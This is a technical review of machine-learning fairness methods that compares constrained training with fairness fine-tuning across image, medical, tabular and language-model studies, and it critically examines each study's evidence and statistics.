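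The critic's accuracy at predicting sex from the features fell from 97.4% to 56.0%. Cherepanova and colleagues take this to mean that the features no longer depend on sex. But women make up 56% of the people, so a critic that labels everyone female would get the same score even if the features still revealed sex. Training a new classifier on the finished features would be a better test.

### Harm along another attribute

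A method can also close a gap between the sexes by opening one between age groups. Suppose four groups of equal size have these accuracies:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 80% | 90% |
| Older women | 80% | 80% |
| Younger men | 90% | 90% |
| Older men | 90% | 80% |

The 10-point gap between women and men disappears, but a new 10-point gap appears between younger and older people. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering.

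In Cherepanova and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays, an equal-loss penalty reduced the AUC gap between the sexes most for consolidation, a condition in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The gap fell from 0.088 to 0.016 on the test images, while differences between age groups grew. Most of the reduction was levelling down, since men's AUC fell by 0.061 and women's rose by 0.011.

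The evidence is weak, however, because splitting the small test set by age leaves very few images in each group. On the much larger validation set, the penalty slightly raised the AUC for consolidation for both sexes, from 0.681 to 0.699 for men and from 0.687 to 0.698 for women. The levelling down on the test images may therefore be due to chance.

Their face-recognition evidence is stronger. They took the network they had trained with a larger margin for women and tested it on a separate set of faces labelled by race.

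| Group | Standard network | Larger margin for women | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 93.3% | 88.8% | 4.5 |
| Asian | 90.2% | 85.6% | 4.6 |
| Caucasian | 94.1% | 90.1% | 4.0 |
| Indian | 94.7% | 92.1% | 2.6 |

Every group lost accuracy. Asian people, for whom the standard network was already least accurate, lost the most, and the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy grew from 4.5 to 6.5 points. The adjustment was meant to narrow the gap between men and women, but it widened that gap on new people.

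Such side effects are common on tabular data too. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 methods on five datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, and repeated each experiment 20 times. Targeting one attribute made the model less fair on another in 57.5% of cases on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method. The decline was large and statistically significant in 29.1% of cases. This figure is more informative than the 57.5%, because a method with no real effect on the second attribute would still make the model slightly less fair on it about half the time by chance.

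The obvious remedy is to target both attributes at once. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy about as much as targeting one attribute did, but reduced the F1 score about twice as much. They calculated the F1 score so that both categories counted equally, even if one was rare.

### Does fine-tuning protect the people it does not target?

Fine-tuning might cause fewer side effects because it changes fewer weights. If the representation is frozen and only the last layer is retrained, two people with identical features still get the same score.

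Changing only a few weights can still change many decisions. A large enough change to one constant in the last layer would make the model label everyone blond. Each feature also affects many people. If a feature responds to both femininity and youth, reducing its weight to help blond men also changes the scores of young women. The correction by Ţifrea and colleagues limits such changes more directly, because its objective penalises distance from the original predictions. That penalty is an average, so it can still allow large changes for a small group.

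Balancing on one attribute does not protect another either. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a chest X-ray dataset built for detecting pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. In the training data, whether a patient had a pacemaker matched whether they had an effusion for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. A network that relied only on the pacemaker would therefore be 15 percentage points more accurate for the first sex.

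This dataset had equal numbers of men and women, and half of each had an effusion. A set balanced by sex and label would have the same proportions as the training data, so retraining the last layer on it would not train the network to ignore the pacemaker. Balancing by pacemaker and label would remove the overall link between pacemakers and effusions, even though the disparity the developer noticed was between the sexes.

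Alloula and colleagues modelled this on a real X-ray classifier that performed better for one sex. Balancing its data by sex had not helped, and later work traced the disparity to chest drains and ECG wires, which men and women had at different rates. In their own experiments with four methods and four datasets, some choices of groups gave worse results than standard training. They tested only methods that act during training, so the conclusion about last-layer retraining is inferred from how they built the data.

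A developer could balance on several attributes at once, but the balanced set would shrink quickly. Mao and colleagues had 1,569 pictures of blond men. If 10% of them were older, a set balanced by hair, sex and age could include only about 157 pictures from each of its eight groups, or about 1,250 in all instead of 6,276.

No published study appears to have compared constrained training with fairness fine-tuning on an attribute that neither targeted, so the case for fine-tuning on this point rests on argument alone.

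### When the population changes

An unchanged classifier can become less fair when its patients change. As with balancing a dataset, a different mix of ill and healthy patients can change the accuracy-equality difference and the demographic parity gap while the equalized-odds difference stays the same. If ill patients' scans also look different at a new hospital, equalized odds can fail too.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston collection, using standard training and five alternatives, and tested them on five collections from elsewhere. The populations differ greatly. For example, 20.0% of the Boston images show an effusion, compared with 38.6% in a Californian collection and 5.9% in a Spanish one.

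On the Boston data, several methods closed large gaps with little loss of overall AUC. With standard training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100, and some of the other methods removed that difference.

Overall performance carried over reliably to the other collections, but fairness did not. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between networks' fairness in Boston and their fairness elsewhere for 16 pairs of condition and sensitive attribute. The correlation was 0.98 for effusion and age. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and sex and race combined, it was −0.50, so the networks that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five of the 16 pairs and below 0.5 for three more.

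They also worked out where a new gap comes from:

gap in the new population = gap in the old one + (change in women's error rate − change in men's error rate)

One network trained on the Californian data misclassified ill patients as healthy at almost the same rate for both sexes. On the Boston data, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

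A developer who has only the original data needs another way to choose a network that will stay fair in new populations. In 42 tests, choosing the network whose representation contained the least information about patients' demographic group worked better, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap on that data. Among the training methods, adversarial removal of demographic information gave the smallest gaps in new populations. The published p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, overstate the certainty of these results. They are far too small for 42 tests and seem to come from 1,000 random resamples of them.

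This is a better result for adversarial removal than the one from face recognition. That may be partly because Yang and colleagues considered only networks whose overall AUC was close to the best standard network's, which excluded severe losses. However, they compared gaps rather than each group's performance, so there could still be some levelling down. When the task was to identify healthy patients, networks with smaller gaps in error rates also had larger gaps in calibration, meaning that the reliability of their predicted probabilities differed more between groups.

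The result may be a reason for caution about last-layer fine-tuning, which can stop a classifier from using demographic information but leaves that information in the representation. Yang and colleagues did not test whether ignoring the information protects fairness in a new population as well as removing it does.

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied two medical applications and concluded that the success of any mitigation strategy depends strongly on the structure of the shift. They propose statistical tests to identify that structure, for example by checking whether only the frequency of a disease differs or the images differ too. They also found that real shifts can be more complex than researchers often assume. A hospital with labelled local cases could run such tests and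 then fine-tune the network on its own patients, but small local groups would still be a problem for the fine-tuning.

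## What changes when the starting point is a large pre-trained model?

Most developers now start with a general model that another organisation has trained on a very large collection of images, text or tables, and adapt it to their own task. Training for fairness "from the start" can then mean either that the organisation includes fairness in pre-training or that the developer adds a fairness term when first adapting the model. Fair pre-training is worth the effort only if its effects last through adaptation, so researchers first asked whether bias from pre-training persists after adaptation.

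### Does bias from pre-training survive adaptation?

An early test, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), reduced a language model's bias, replaced its final layer, and then fine-tuned the whole model on new tasks, such as detecting hate speech, without further fairness measures. The paper reports that this approach was effective. Steed and colleagues named the underlying idea the bias transfer hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022). According to *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), Steed's team and most others who tested the hypothesis on fine-tuned language models found little evidence of transfer. Those tests mainly covered models that fill in missing words, and they often used different metrics before and after fine-tuning.

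In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) deliberately built bias into a pretrained image model. They trained one ResNet-50 to tell men from women in CelebA, and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 pictures for each of 11 other attributes. The network that began as a sex classifier had a larger gap in false positive rates than the others for four attributes, including blond hair, but not for the other seven.

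Networks inherited more bias when the attribute was closely tied to sex and harder to see than sex. More data reduced the inherited bias. The starting point stopped affecting bias at about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Changing the fine-tuning data also reduced bias. In one CelebA experiment, raising the share of women among the pictures with the attribute from 20% to 30% cut the bias almost in half without reducing performance.

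An earlier study found that bias persisted even when the new data did not contain it. Wang and Russakovsky, who retrained every layer, attribute their different result to that study's frozen layers. A developer with few examples and a frozen representation therefore has the most reason to worry about where the representation came from.

Developers can also adapt a language model without changing any weights, by describing the task in a prompt. Sivakumar and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two occupations. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male. The results with a task prompt and those without one had a correlation of at least 0.94 for every model. The pattern of bias therefore persisted, but its size could change. In Llama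 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a prompt that gave no examples.

The most direct recent test comes from Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They asked language models questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. If a model gives "women" a probability of 0.06 and "men" 0.02, the shares are 75% and 25%, a gap of 50 points. Their training objective has four parts:

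- It lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer.
- It raises the probability of the other answer.
- It penalises the squared difference between the two probabilities.
- It keeps the model close to the original on neutral prompts.

The first two parts alone could push the model past equality and into the opposite stereotype, which the third part discourages.

Arzaghi and colleagues then used three treated models on Adult, German credit records and census employment data, both as feature extractors and as fine-tuned classifiers. They chose each final model by accuracy alone, not fairness. Disparities fell in most settings without a significant loss of predictive performance, and adding mitigation at the task stage reduced them further. Fairness gains made before fine-tuning can therefore persist after it, but they do not replace mitigation at the task stage.

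### Fairness built into pre-training

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) add a fairness term to pre-training in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*. A tabular foundation model reads a table of labelled cases, such as past borrowers and whether each repaid, along with new cases, and predicts the new cases' labels in one pass. The user never trains the model, so there is no later training run in which to add a fairness constraint.

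Their model, FairTFM, learned from 300,000 synthetic tables, each with 150 rows. For each table, the program removed one column at random and treated it as the sensitive attribute, dividing it into groups if it was numerical. This required no real demographic data. The network has two heads, or output modules, on top of its shared layers. One predicts the label and the other predicts the sensitive attribute:

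total loss = label loss + *λ* × sensitive-attribute loss

Minimising this would normally make the shared layers better at detecting the sensitive attribute. To prevent that, a gradient reversal layer below the second head flips the sign of its gradient, so the shared layers receive

gradient of label loss − *λ* × gradient of sensitive-attribute loss

The second head plays the same role as the critic in other adversarial methods. A bank using the finished model would mark sex as the sensitive attribute in its past cases, but would not need to supply the sex of new applicants.

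The best-controlled comparison for FairTFM is with nanoTabPFN, which has the same basic network, synthetic data source and training budget but none of the fairness components. On ten real tasks, FairTFM with *λ* = 0.7 had nearly the same accuracy as nanoTabPFN, and its demographic parity and equalized-odds gaps were smaller for most of training. With *λ* = 25, the gaps were much smaller but accuracy was lower.

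The full benchmark has 120 tasks, one for each combination of five prediction targets from US census survey data (such as income or employment), three sensitive attributes (sex, age and race) and eight states. The table shows averages over all 120. TabPFNv2.5 is a leading tabular model with no fairness term.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
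| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 0.801 | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 0.733 | 0.107 | 0.134 |
| FairTFM, *λ* = 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.754 | 0.077 | 0.098 |
| FairTFM, *λ* = 1 | 72.6% | 0.751 | 0.075 | 0.091 |
| FairTFM, *λ* = 10 | 71.1% | 0.743 | 0.063 | 0.076 |
| FairTFM, *λ* = 25 | 68.8% | 0.731 | 0.059 | 0.072 |

The smallest of these penalty weights, 0.7, produced most of the improvement. Raising the weight to 25 cut the equalized-odds difference by only another 0.026 and lowered accuracy by four points.

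Kenfack and colleagues summarise the results as a 32–75% improvement in fairness over the strongest tabular model, with a 2–11% loss of accuracy. The 2% figure comes from a comparison with XGBoost, a decision-tree method; the relative loss against TabPFNv2.5 was 5–11%. TabPFNv2.5 is also a stronger model, so the fairness term does not explain the whole difference in accuracy or fairness. A comparison with the matched model would show how much the term contributes, but the paper does not give that model's averages over the 120 tasks.

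In another test, Kenfack and colleagues did compare FairTFM with the matched model, nanoTabPFN. On three income tasks, they trained a new classifier to recover the sensitive attribute from each trained model's features. Its AUC was 0.746 for nanoTabPFN and 0.542 for FairTFM with *λ* = 25, where guessing gives 0.5. Cherepanova and colleagues did not run this kind of test on their face-recognition features.

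On 12 other tasks, including Adult and COMPAS, FairTFM with *λ* = 0.7 had an equalized-odds difference of 0.056. XGBoost trained under an equalized-odds constraint reached 0.083 at best, but was more accurate (77.8% versus 75.2%). The constraint appears to have had very little effect, however. Relaxing its tolerance from 0.01 to 0.90, which would permit almost any gap, only raised the difference on test data from 0.084 to 0.088. Overfitting may have made the constraint ineffective, as it did the penalties on CelebA.

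Kenfack and colleagues did not fine-tune nanoTabPFN for fairness, so their experiments cannot show whether it is better to intervene during pre-training. Pre-training also fixes the trade-off parameter *λ* for everyone who uses the model. A bank can choose among the released versions, but getting a different trade-off would require another pre-training run.

### Fairness at the first adaptation

Ordinary pre-training is not a reliable substitute for a fairness term. In their 2026 benchmark, Tan and colleagues found that starting from ImageNet weights raised overall performance without consistently narrowing the gaps between demographic groups. Large vision-language models were more accurate on average than networks trained for one task, but their gaps were similar, and larger model size was only weakly associated with better fairness.

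Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, add the constraint when the developer adapts the model. FairSplit divides the representation into a Fair Space, which the classifier uses, and a Sensitive Space, which it ignores. For each feature, the program calculates

share = (variance within demographic groups) / (variance within classes + variance within demographic groups)

A feature that tracks the label varies little within each class, so its share is high. If its variance is 2 within classes and 6 within demographic groups, its share is 6 / (2 + 6) = 0.75. Features with a share above 0.5 go to the Fair Space. Training penalizes statistical dependence between the Fair Space and the sensitive attribute, and rewards that dependence in the Sensitive Space. The network can then encode information about sex in the Sensitive Space, which is not part of the classifier's input.

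They first fine-tuned all of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, to predict whether a person in FairFace was at least 30. They then tried three frozen models, training only a small projection on top. For these, they learned the Fair Space on one CelebA attribute, high cheekbones, then fitted a new linear layer to predict age from that space without sex labels. The table gives the gaps between the sexes in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

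| Pretrained model | Demographic parity gap, standard | With FairSplit | Gap in true positive rates, standard | With FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 23.0 | 9.5 | 22.3 | 8.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, frozen | 21.4 | 9.1 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, frozen | 23.4 | 12.2 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14, frozen | 23.5 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

In every case, FairSplit kept at least 95% of the standard model's average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks examples. The results show that a developer can roughly halve these gaps while keeping the large model frozen, and that the benefit can carry over to a related task. They do not show that constraining the first adaptation works better than correcting it afterwards, because Shkabrii and colleagues compared FairSplit only with standard training and other constrained methods.

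FairSplit still depends on good labels for the sensitive attribute. On another CelebA task, predicting attractiveness, it cut the parity gap from 52.8 to 18.3 points. With 30% of the sex labels missing, the gap was 28.0 points, and with 30% of them wrong, the improvement disappeared. The separation is also incomplete, since a non-linear classifier could recover the sensitive attribute from the Fair Space.

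### Adapters and separately held group labels

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, so many developers train a low-rank adapter instead. It leaves each original weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

new matrix = original matrix + *B* × *A*

A typical matrix in ViT-Base is 768 by 768, so it has 589,824 weights. A rank-4 adapter for that matrix has only 6,144 weights, because *B* is 768 by 4 and *A* is 4 by 768. *B* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. Developers usually attach adapters to matrices throughout the network, so adapters can change the representation, which last-layer fine-tuning cannot do.

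Kamalaruban, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, use adapters to keep group labels away from the developer. The developer has pictures with task labels, an auditor has similar pictures with sex labels, and both have the same frozen model. The auditor trains an adapter that helps the model predict sex and sends only the adapter. The developer can then use it in one of three ways:

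- **Unlearning** subtracts a multiple of the auditor's adapter from the model before training the task adapter.
- **Adversarial training** alternates between the two parties, with the auditor's adapter learning to make sex harder to predict.
- **Orthogonality** adds a penalty meant to keep the task adapter from using the same directions as the sex adapter.

The table shows results for two CelebA tasks, averaged over three runs.

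| Method | Bald: accuracy | Bald: gap in true positive rates | Blond: accuracy | Blond: gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 98.3% | 0.433 | 93.7% | 0.167 |
| Unlearning | 98.3% | 0.429 | 93.8% | 0.216 |
| Adversarial training | 95.0% | 0.025 | 91.4% | 0.157 |
| Orthogonality | 98.6% | 0.017 | 93.9% | 0.158 |

Orthogonality's large improvement on baldness is based on very few people, since the published rates imply that the test set contained only about three bald women. Ordinary fine-tuning missed about half of them, and orthogonality found them all. The test set should contain about 260 blond men, so the improvement of 0.009 on blond hair amounts to two or three men. Kamalaruban and colleagues also split CelebA at random, so the same celebrities can appear in the training and test pictures.

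The orthogonality penalty, as printed, also pushes the task adapter towards copying the sex adapter. Suppose the task adapter and the sex adapter each use one direction, *a* and *s*, both of length 1. They are orthogonal when *a* · *s* = 0, but the penalty is (*a* · *s* − 1)², which is 1 when the directions are orthogonal and 0 when they are identical. The code may use a different formula. So far, the experiments support the division of labour between developer and auditor more than they support any of the three methods. Even that division protects privacy only partly, because the developer receives an adapter trained to recognise sex.

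### Language models that make decisions about people

Some developers now give tabular records to a language model by turning each row into a sentence. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with conventional classifiers on six tasks from Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset. They tested eight prompting methods that use up to 16 examples, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on the full training data. The fine-tuning had no fairness term, but in some versions they first corrected the training data to weaken its link with the sensitive attribute.

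Fine-tuning on corrected data reduced the gap in true positive rates by 54% on average compared with prompting, and raised accuracy by 11%. Compared with conventional classifiers that used bias mitigation, fine-tuning predicted significantly better in 9 of 24 comparisons but was significantly fairer in none of 18. Fine-tuning cost $8.32 and took 1.1 hours on average per task and method. Prompting newer models, including GPT-5, did not change the overall result on the Adult dataset, though developers have since released stronger models.

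The COMPAS results for race are the most informative. The F1 score measures predictive performance, and the last column compares how often each method correctly identified people who did not reoffend.

| Method | F1 | Demographic parity gap | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 0.642 | 0.608 | 0.778 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.670 | 0.432 | 0.618 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on corrected data | 0.664 | 0.117 | 0.051 |
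| Conventional, no mitigation | 0.641 | 0.287 | 0.236 |
| Conventional, corrected data | 0.640 | 0.080 | 0.058 |
| Conventional, adversarial constrained training | 0.646 | 0.137 | 0.113 |

GPT-4o-mini had a very large gap before any fine-tuning on COMPAS records. After fine-tuning on the full training set, the gap was still more than twice that of conventional classifiers trained on the same kind of data. This looks like bias inherited from pre-training, and correcting the fine-tuning data almost eliminated it, much as Wang and Russakovsky found for images. Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of only 0.117 after ordinary fine-tuning, so the gap depended heavily on the starting model. But Li and colleagues did not design the study to test inheritance, and they repeated the evaluations rather than the fine-tuning, so part of the difference may come from variation between training runs.

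Data correction can also make a model fairer by making it less accurate. On the Adult dataset, one method cut GPT-4o-mini's parity gap between the sexes from 0.168 to 0.017. But the model's balanced accuracy fell from 0.794 to 0.574, not far above the 0.5 it would get by always giving the same answer.

Li and colleagues also explain that earlier studies of prompting reported better fairness because their test sets had equal numbers from each group. On Adult, moving from a balanced test set to one with the natural proportions raised the average demographic parity gap by 138% and the average gap in true positive rates by 50%. The change in group proportions can account for the first increase but not the second. The second is probably at least partly noise, because each test set had only 512 people and high-earning women are rare in Adult.

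## When is each approach preferable?

A developer who has only a finished model cannot use constrained training. When both approaches are possible, the choice depends mainly on the conditions in this table.

| Condition | Favours constrained training | Favours fairness fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Control of the whole training run | Trained weights only |
| Group labels | Thousands, with many from the smallest group | Dozens or hundreds |
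| Computing time | One run at one setting | An existing model, or many settings to try |
| Fairness target | Fixed in advance | Likely to change |
| Learned features | Standard training misses what the rare group needs | A new last layer works well on fresh data |

Both approaches can produce a classifier that does not need the sensitive attribute to make decisions about new people. If an organisation is allowed to use the attribute for each decision, it can also consider post-processing.

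### Access, computing time and changing targets

Even developers who train their own models may not control the training objective. Ţifrea and colleagues give the example of automated machine-learning platforms, which set the objective for the customer. Developers who use random forests cannot train them with MinDiff, because random forests do not learn by gradients, but they can still adjust the scores with a separate correction.

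Suppose a full training run takes time *T*, a fine-tuning run takes *t*, and the developer wants to try *k* settings. The totals are

constrained training = *k* × *T*

standard training, then fine-tuning = *T* + *k* × *t*

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned their medical networks for a tenth as many passes as the original training. If each fine-tuning run therefore takes a tenth as long as a full training run, trying eight settings takes as long as 8 full runs with constrained training and 1.8 with fine-tuning, including the original training. For a single setting, constrained training is slightly faster, at 1 full run against 1.1, unless the trained model already exists.

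Correcting a trained model also saves training when the definition of fairness changes, because the same base model can be reused. Ţifrea and colleagues compared methods for three definitions of fairness and needed only two base models, one per dataset, for all their corrections.

These savings may not matter when there are plenty of labels and one fixed target. In the 2026 benchmark by Tan and colleagues, carefully tuned constrained training scored better on equalized odds than last-layer retraining on six of seven datasets.

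### When few people have group labels

Ţifrea and colleagues also tested what happens when sensitive-attribute labels are very scarce. They kept the sex labels for only 0.1% of the training data in the Adult dataset, which is a few dozen people, about a third of them women. Both methods could still use everyone's income label.

The constrained model was a network with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained with MinDiff. Its prediction loss covered all the training data, but the MinDiff penalty covered only the people with sex labels. The alternative was the same kind of network trained without a penalty, with a correction added to its scores afterward. The correction came from a smaller network, with one hidden layer of 64 units, trained with the same MinDiff penalty.

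With MinDiff built into training, the gap in false positive rates soon vanished on the labelled training examples, while the gap on test data kept growing. When everyone had a sex label, the gap was small on both training and test data.

Early stopping limited this overfitting but left a poor classifier. Ţifrea and colleagues compared that classifier with a deliberately crude baseline, which keeps the original model's answer with probability *p* and otherwise gives the favourable answer. This multiplies the gap by *p*, so cutting a gap of 0.12 to 0.03 means ignoring the records of three-quarters of people. With so few labels, MinDiff did little better than this baseline, if at all. The separate correction reached similarly small gaps with a much lower error rate, even without early stopping.

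Fine-tuning a trained model may be preferable when learning the prediction task and satisfying the fairness penalty need different amounts of training. For example, learning to predict income from tens of thousands of records takes many passes through the data, but if the penalty is computed on only a few dozen people, a large network can quickly memorise them and satisfy it. When the two are trained together, stopping late overfits the penalty, and stopping early leaves the network without having learned enough about income. With fine-tuning, the developer can finish training the income model first and then decide how long to train for fairness.

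Measuring the correction's distance from the original predictions also requires no labels, so it can use all the training data. The correction's small size may have helped too, by limiting its capacity to memorise. The experiment changed both the size of the trainable part and the order of training at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

This was a proof of concept on one dataset with one penalty. Ţifrea and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which constrained training did not fail when 10% of the data had sensitive-attribute labels, which would be several thousand people in a dataset like Adult. Constrained training probably starts to fail when the number of labels drops to somewhere between a few thousand and a few dozen.

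### How much balance does the second stage need?

Last-layer fine-tuning usually starts by cutting every group to the size of the smallest one. When rare examples are expensive to collect, this wastes most of the other data. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether exact balance is necessary in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*.

Their theory describes a classifier with one set of features for the label and another for the sensitive attribute. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ measure how clearly each set separates its two categories, a group's accuracy is

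Φ((*m*₁ ± *τm*₂ ± *b*) / √(*m*₁ + *τ*²*m*₂))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *τ* is the relative weight on the sensitive features and *b* is a constant. The signs depend on the group. With balanced data, the best classifier doesn't use the sensitive features, so *τ* and *b* are zero. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are also both 2, every group has an accuracy of Φ(√2), or 92.1%.

Pan and colleagues calculated the average accuracy across the four groups for 117,649 mixes of training data. A tenth of the mixes reached at least 91.8%, almost as high as the accuracy of an exactly balanced mix.

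A good average can hide a disparity between groups. If *τ* is 0.1 and *b* is 0, the formula gives 93.9% for two groups and 89.7% for the other two. The average is still 91.8%, but the equalized-odds difference is 0.04. A developer who relaxes the balance should check the worst group as well as the average.

In their experiments, Pan and colleagues calculated which change in the mix would raise average group accuracy fastest, and compared it with moving straight towards balance. They tested four datasets with three imbalanced starting mixes each, and their method gave higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 cases. On a subset of CelebA, the results were 80.2% against 69.3%, 64.0% against 51.8%, and 76.9% against 75.5%. They chose starting mixes for which the theory predicted a large difference, so the typical benefit is probably smaller.

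In a test on a synthetic version of Waterbirds, the smallest group had only 28 of the 9,000 pictures.

| Training data | Group sizes | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,124; 28; 6,404; 1,444 | 76.6% | 37.6% |
| Pictures repeated, exact balance | 6,404 in each | 76.8% | 36.6% |
| Pictures repeated, calculated mix | 5,799; 857; 6,404; 811 | 82.1% | 54.1% |
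| Pictures discarded, exact balance | 28 in each | 77.7% | 83.7% |
| Pictures discarded, calculated mix | 190; 28; 209; 27 | 90.1% | 84.8% |

At least one figure in the fourth row must be wrong, because the worst group cannot be more accurate than the average group. Balancing the groups exactly by repetition meant showing each of the 28 rare pictures about 229 times, and it did no better than the original data. When pictures were discarded instead, the calculated mix kept 454 pictures rather than 112 without needing any more rare ones. Some of its advantage may come from having more data.

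Pan and colleagues then applied their mix to the second stage of four last-layer methods, keeping the total amount of data constant. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy stayed about the same for deep feature reweighting and one other method, and stayed about the same or improved for the other two. A developer can therefore replace some of the rare examples in a balanced set with more common ones.

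The calculation needs estimates of *m*₁ and *m*₂. Pan and colleagues estimated them from a standard network's accuracy on each group in the test data, but a developer should use separate validation data. The equalized-odds penalty that Mao and colleagues print measures the right quantity only on balanced data, so anyone who combines it with an uneven mix has to correct the formula first.

### When the features are weak

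Hill and colleagues note that last-layer retraining relies on the model having already learned the useful features during standard training. Yan and colleagues' skin-disease results show what can happen when those features are poor.

A ResNet-50 was trained on one collection of skin images and tested on others. The original network had an AUC of only 0.586 on Fitzpatrick17k, with skin tone as the sensitive attribute, and 0.788 on Atlas, with sex as the sensitive attribute.

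| Method | Fitzpatrick17k, AUC | Equalized-odds gap | Atlas, AUC | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.586 | 0.159 | 0.788 | 0.031 |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 0.571 | 0.113 | 0.774 | 0.024 |
| All weights, balanced data and penalty | 0.587 | 0.123 | 0.779 | 0.040 |
| SWiFT | 0.668 | 0.096 | 0.789 | 0.010 |

On Fitzpatrick17k, last-layer fine-tuning narrowed the gap but did not improve the weak diagnoses. SWiFT, which also changes the representation, narrowed the gap and improved those diagnoses. Training every weight equally did not have the same effect, so the choice of weights seems to matter. On Atlas, where the features were already better, SWiFT barely changed the AUC.

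These results support fine-tuning beyond the last layer when the features are weak. They do not show that training under a constraint from the start would have been even better, because Yan and colleagues did not include it.

A developer can check the features by fitting a new last layer on fresh data, then fine-tuning more of the network on the same data. If the rare group's accuracy improves substantially only when more of the network is fine-tuned, the frozen features are probably the problem.

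### Constraining the last layer and testing the result

A Seldonian algorithm returns a model only if the model passes a statistical test on held-out data. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial J* combines this idea with last-layer fine-tuning:

1. Split the data into a candidate half and a safety half.
2. On the candidate half, train the whole network without any constraint, then train a new last layer under the fairness constraint.
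3. Test the constraint on the safety half, and reject the model if it fails.

In the tutorial's example, a model classifies 23,700 UTKFace photographs by sex. The constraint requires the model's accuracy for each sex to be at least 80% of its accuracy for the other, with 95% confidence. Training the last layer took under ten seconds on an ordinary processor. The limit is loose, since a classifier with 90% accuracy for men and 72% for women would meet it.

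If someone else has already trained the network, the tutorial requires safety data that was not used in the training. The balanced sets of Mao and colleagues would not meet this requirement. A developer also weakens the guarantee by repeatedly adjusting the model until it passes the test on the same safety data.

According to the tutorial's summary, constraining only the last layer worked as well as constraining the whole network, but the Seldonian Toolkit developers have since added a disclaimer that the comparison was not appropriate. The last-layer model used features learned from a large amount of data not counted in the graphs, while the other models started with no learned features. The procedure is a sensible way to test a fine-tuned model, but this example provides no evidence about which approach performs better.

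### Thresholds, and when even a cheap correction does harm

If an organisation may use the sensitive attribute when making each decision, group-specific thresholds require the fewest resources. On census data, Cruz and Hardt found that applying these thresholds to the most accurate available model matched or beat every alternative they tested. The law may forbid group-specific thresholds in some settings, such as US employment tests.

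A low-effort correction does not always improve a model. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (September 2026) tests group-specific thresholds on ordinary classifiers in eight evaluations, in areas such as lending, criminal justice and education. It does not test fine-tuning, so its lessons apply to fine-tuning only by analogy.

When the original demographic parity gap was above 0.2, the thresholds reduced it in 9 of 14 cases. When the gap was below 0.05, they increased it in three of four:

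| Loans and model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Agricultural, logistic regression | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| Agricultural, gradient boosting | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| Consumer, logistic regression | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Consumer, gradient boosting | 0.024 | 0.018 |

These results are weak evidence for a general rule, because the increase in the third row is negligible and the first two rows come from the same dataset, where the sensitive attribute is the type of business.

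The effect on borrowers is more worrying. Before the correction, gradient boosting predicted default for fewer than 4% of consumer borrowers in every income quartile, although those in the lowest quartile were 2.8 times as likely to get that prediction as those in the highest. The correction made the rates nearly equal but raised them to about 40% in every quartile, when only 20% of the borrowers in the data had defaulted.

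The fairness constraint may not be the main cause, because the program's objective also changed: it chose thresholds for balanced accuracy instead of keeping the usual cutoff. The study did not test an unconstrained model with that objective, so its results don't show how much each change contributed.

In four of the five failures among the high-disparity cases, tiny groups determined the result. One test set, for example, included only one Native American defendant. Ignoring groups with fewer than 30 test records reversed all four results.

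The fifth failure was a random forest that predicted students' results. It had memorised its training records, and fitting thresholds to those records raised the gap from 0.235 to 0.363. Fitting them to held-out records instead cut the gap to 0.007. Fine-tuning a network on examples it has already memorised carries a similar risk.

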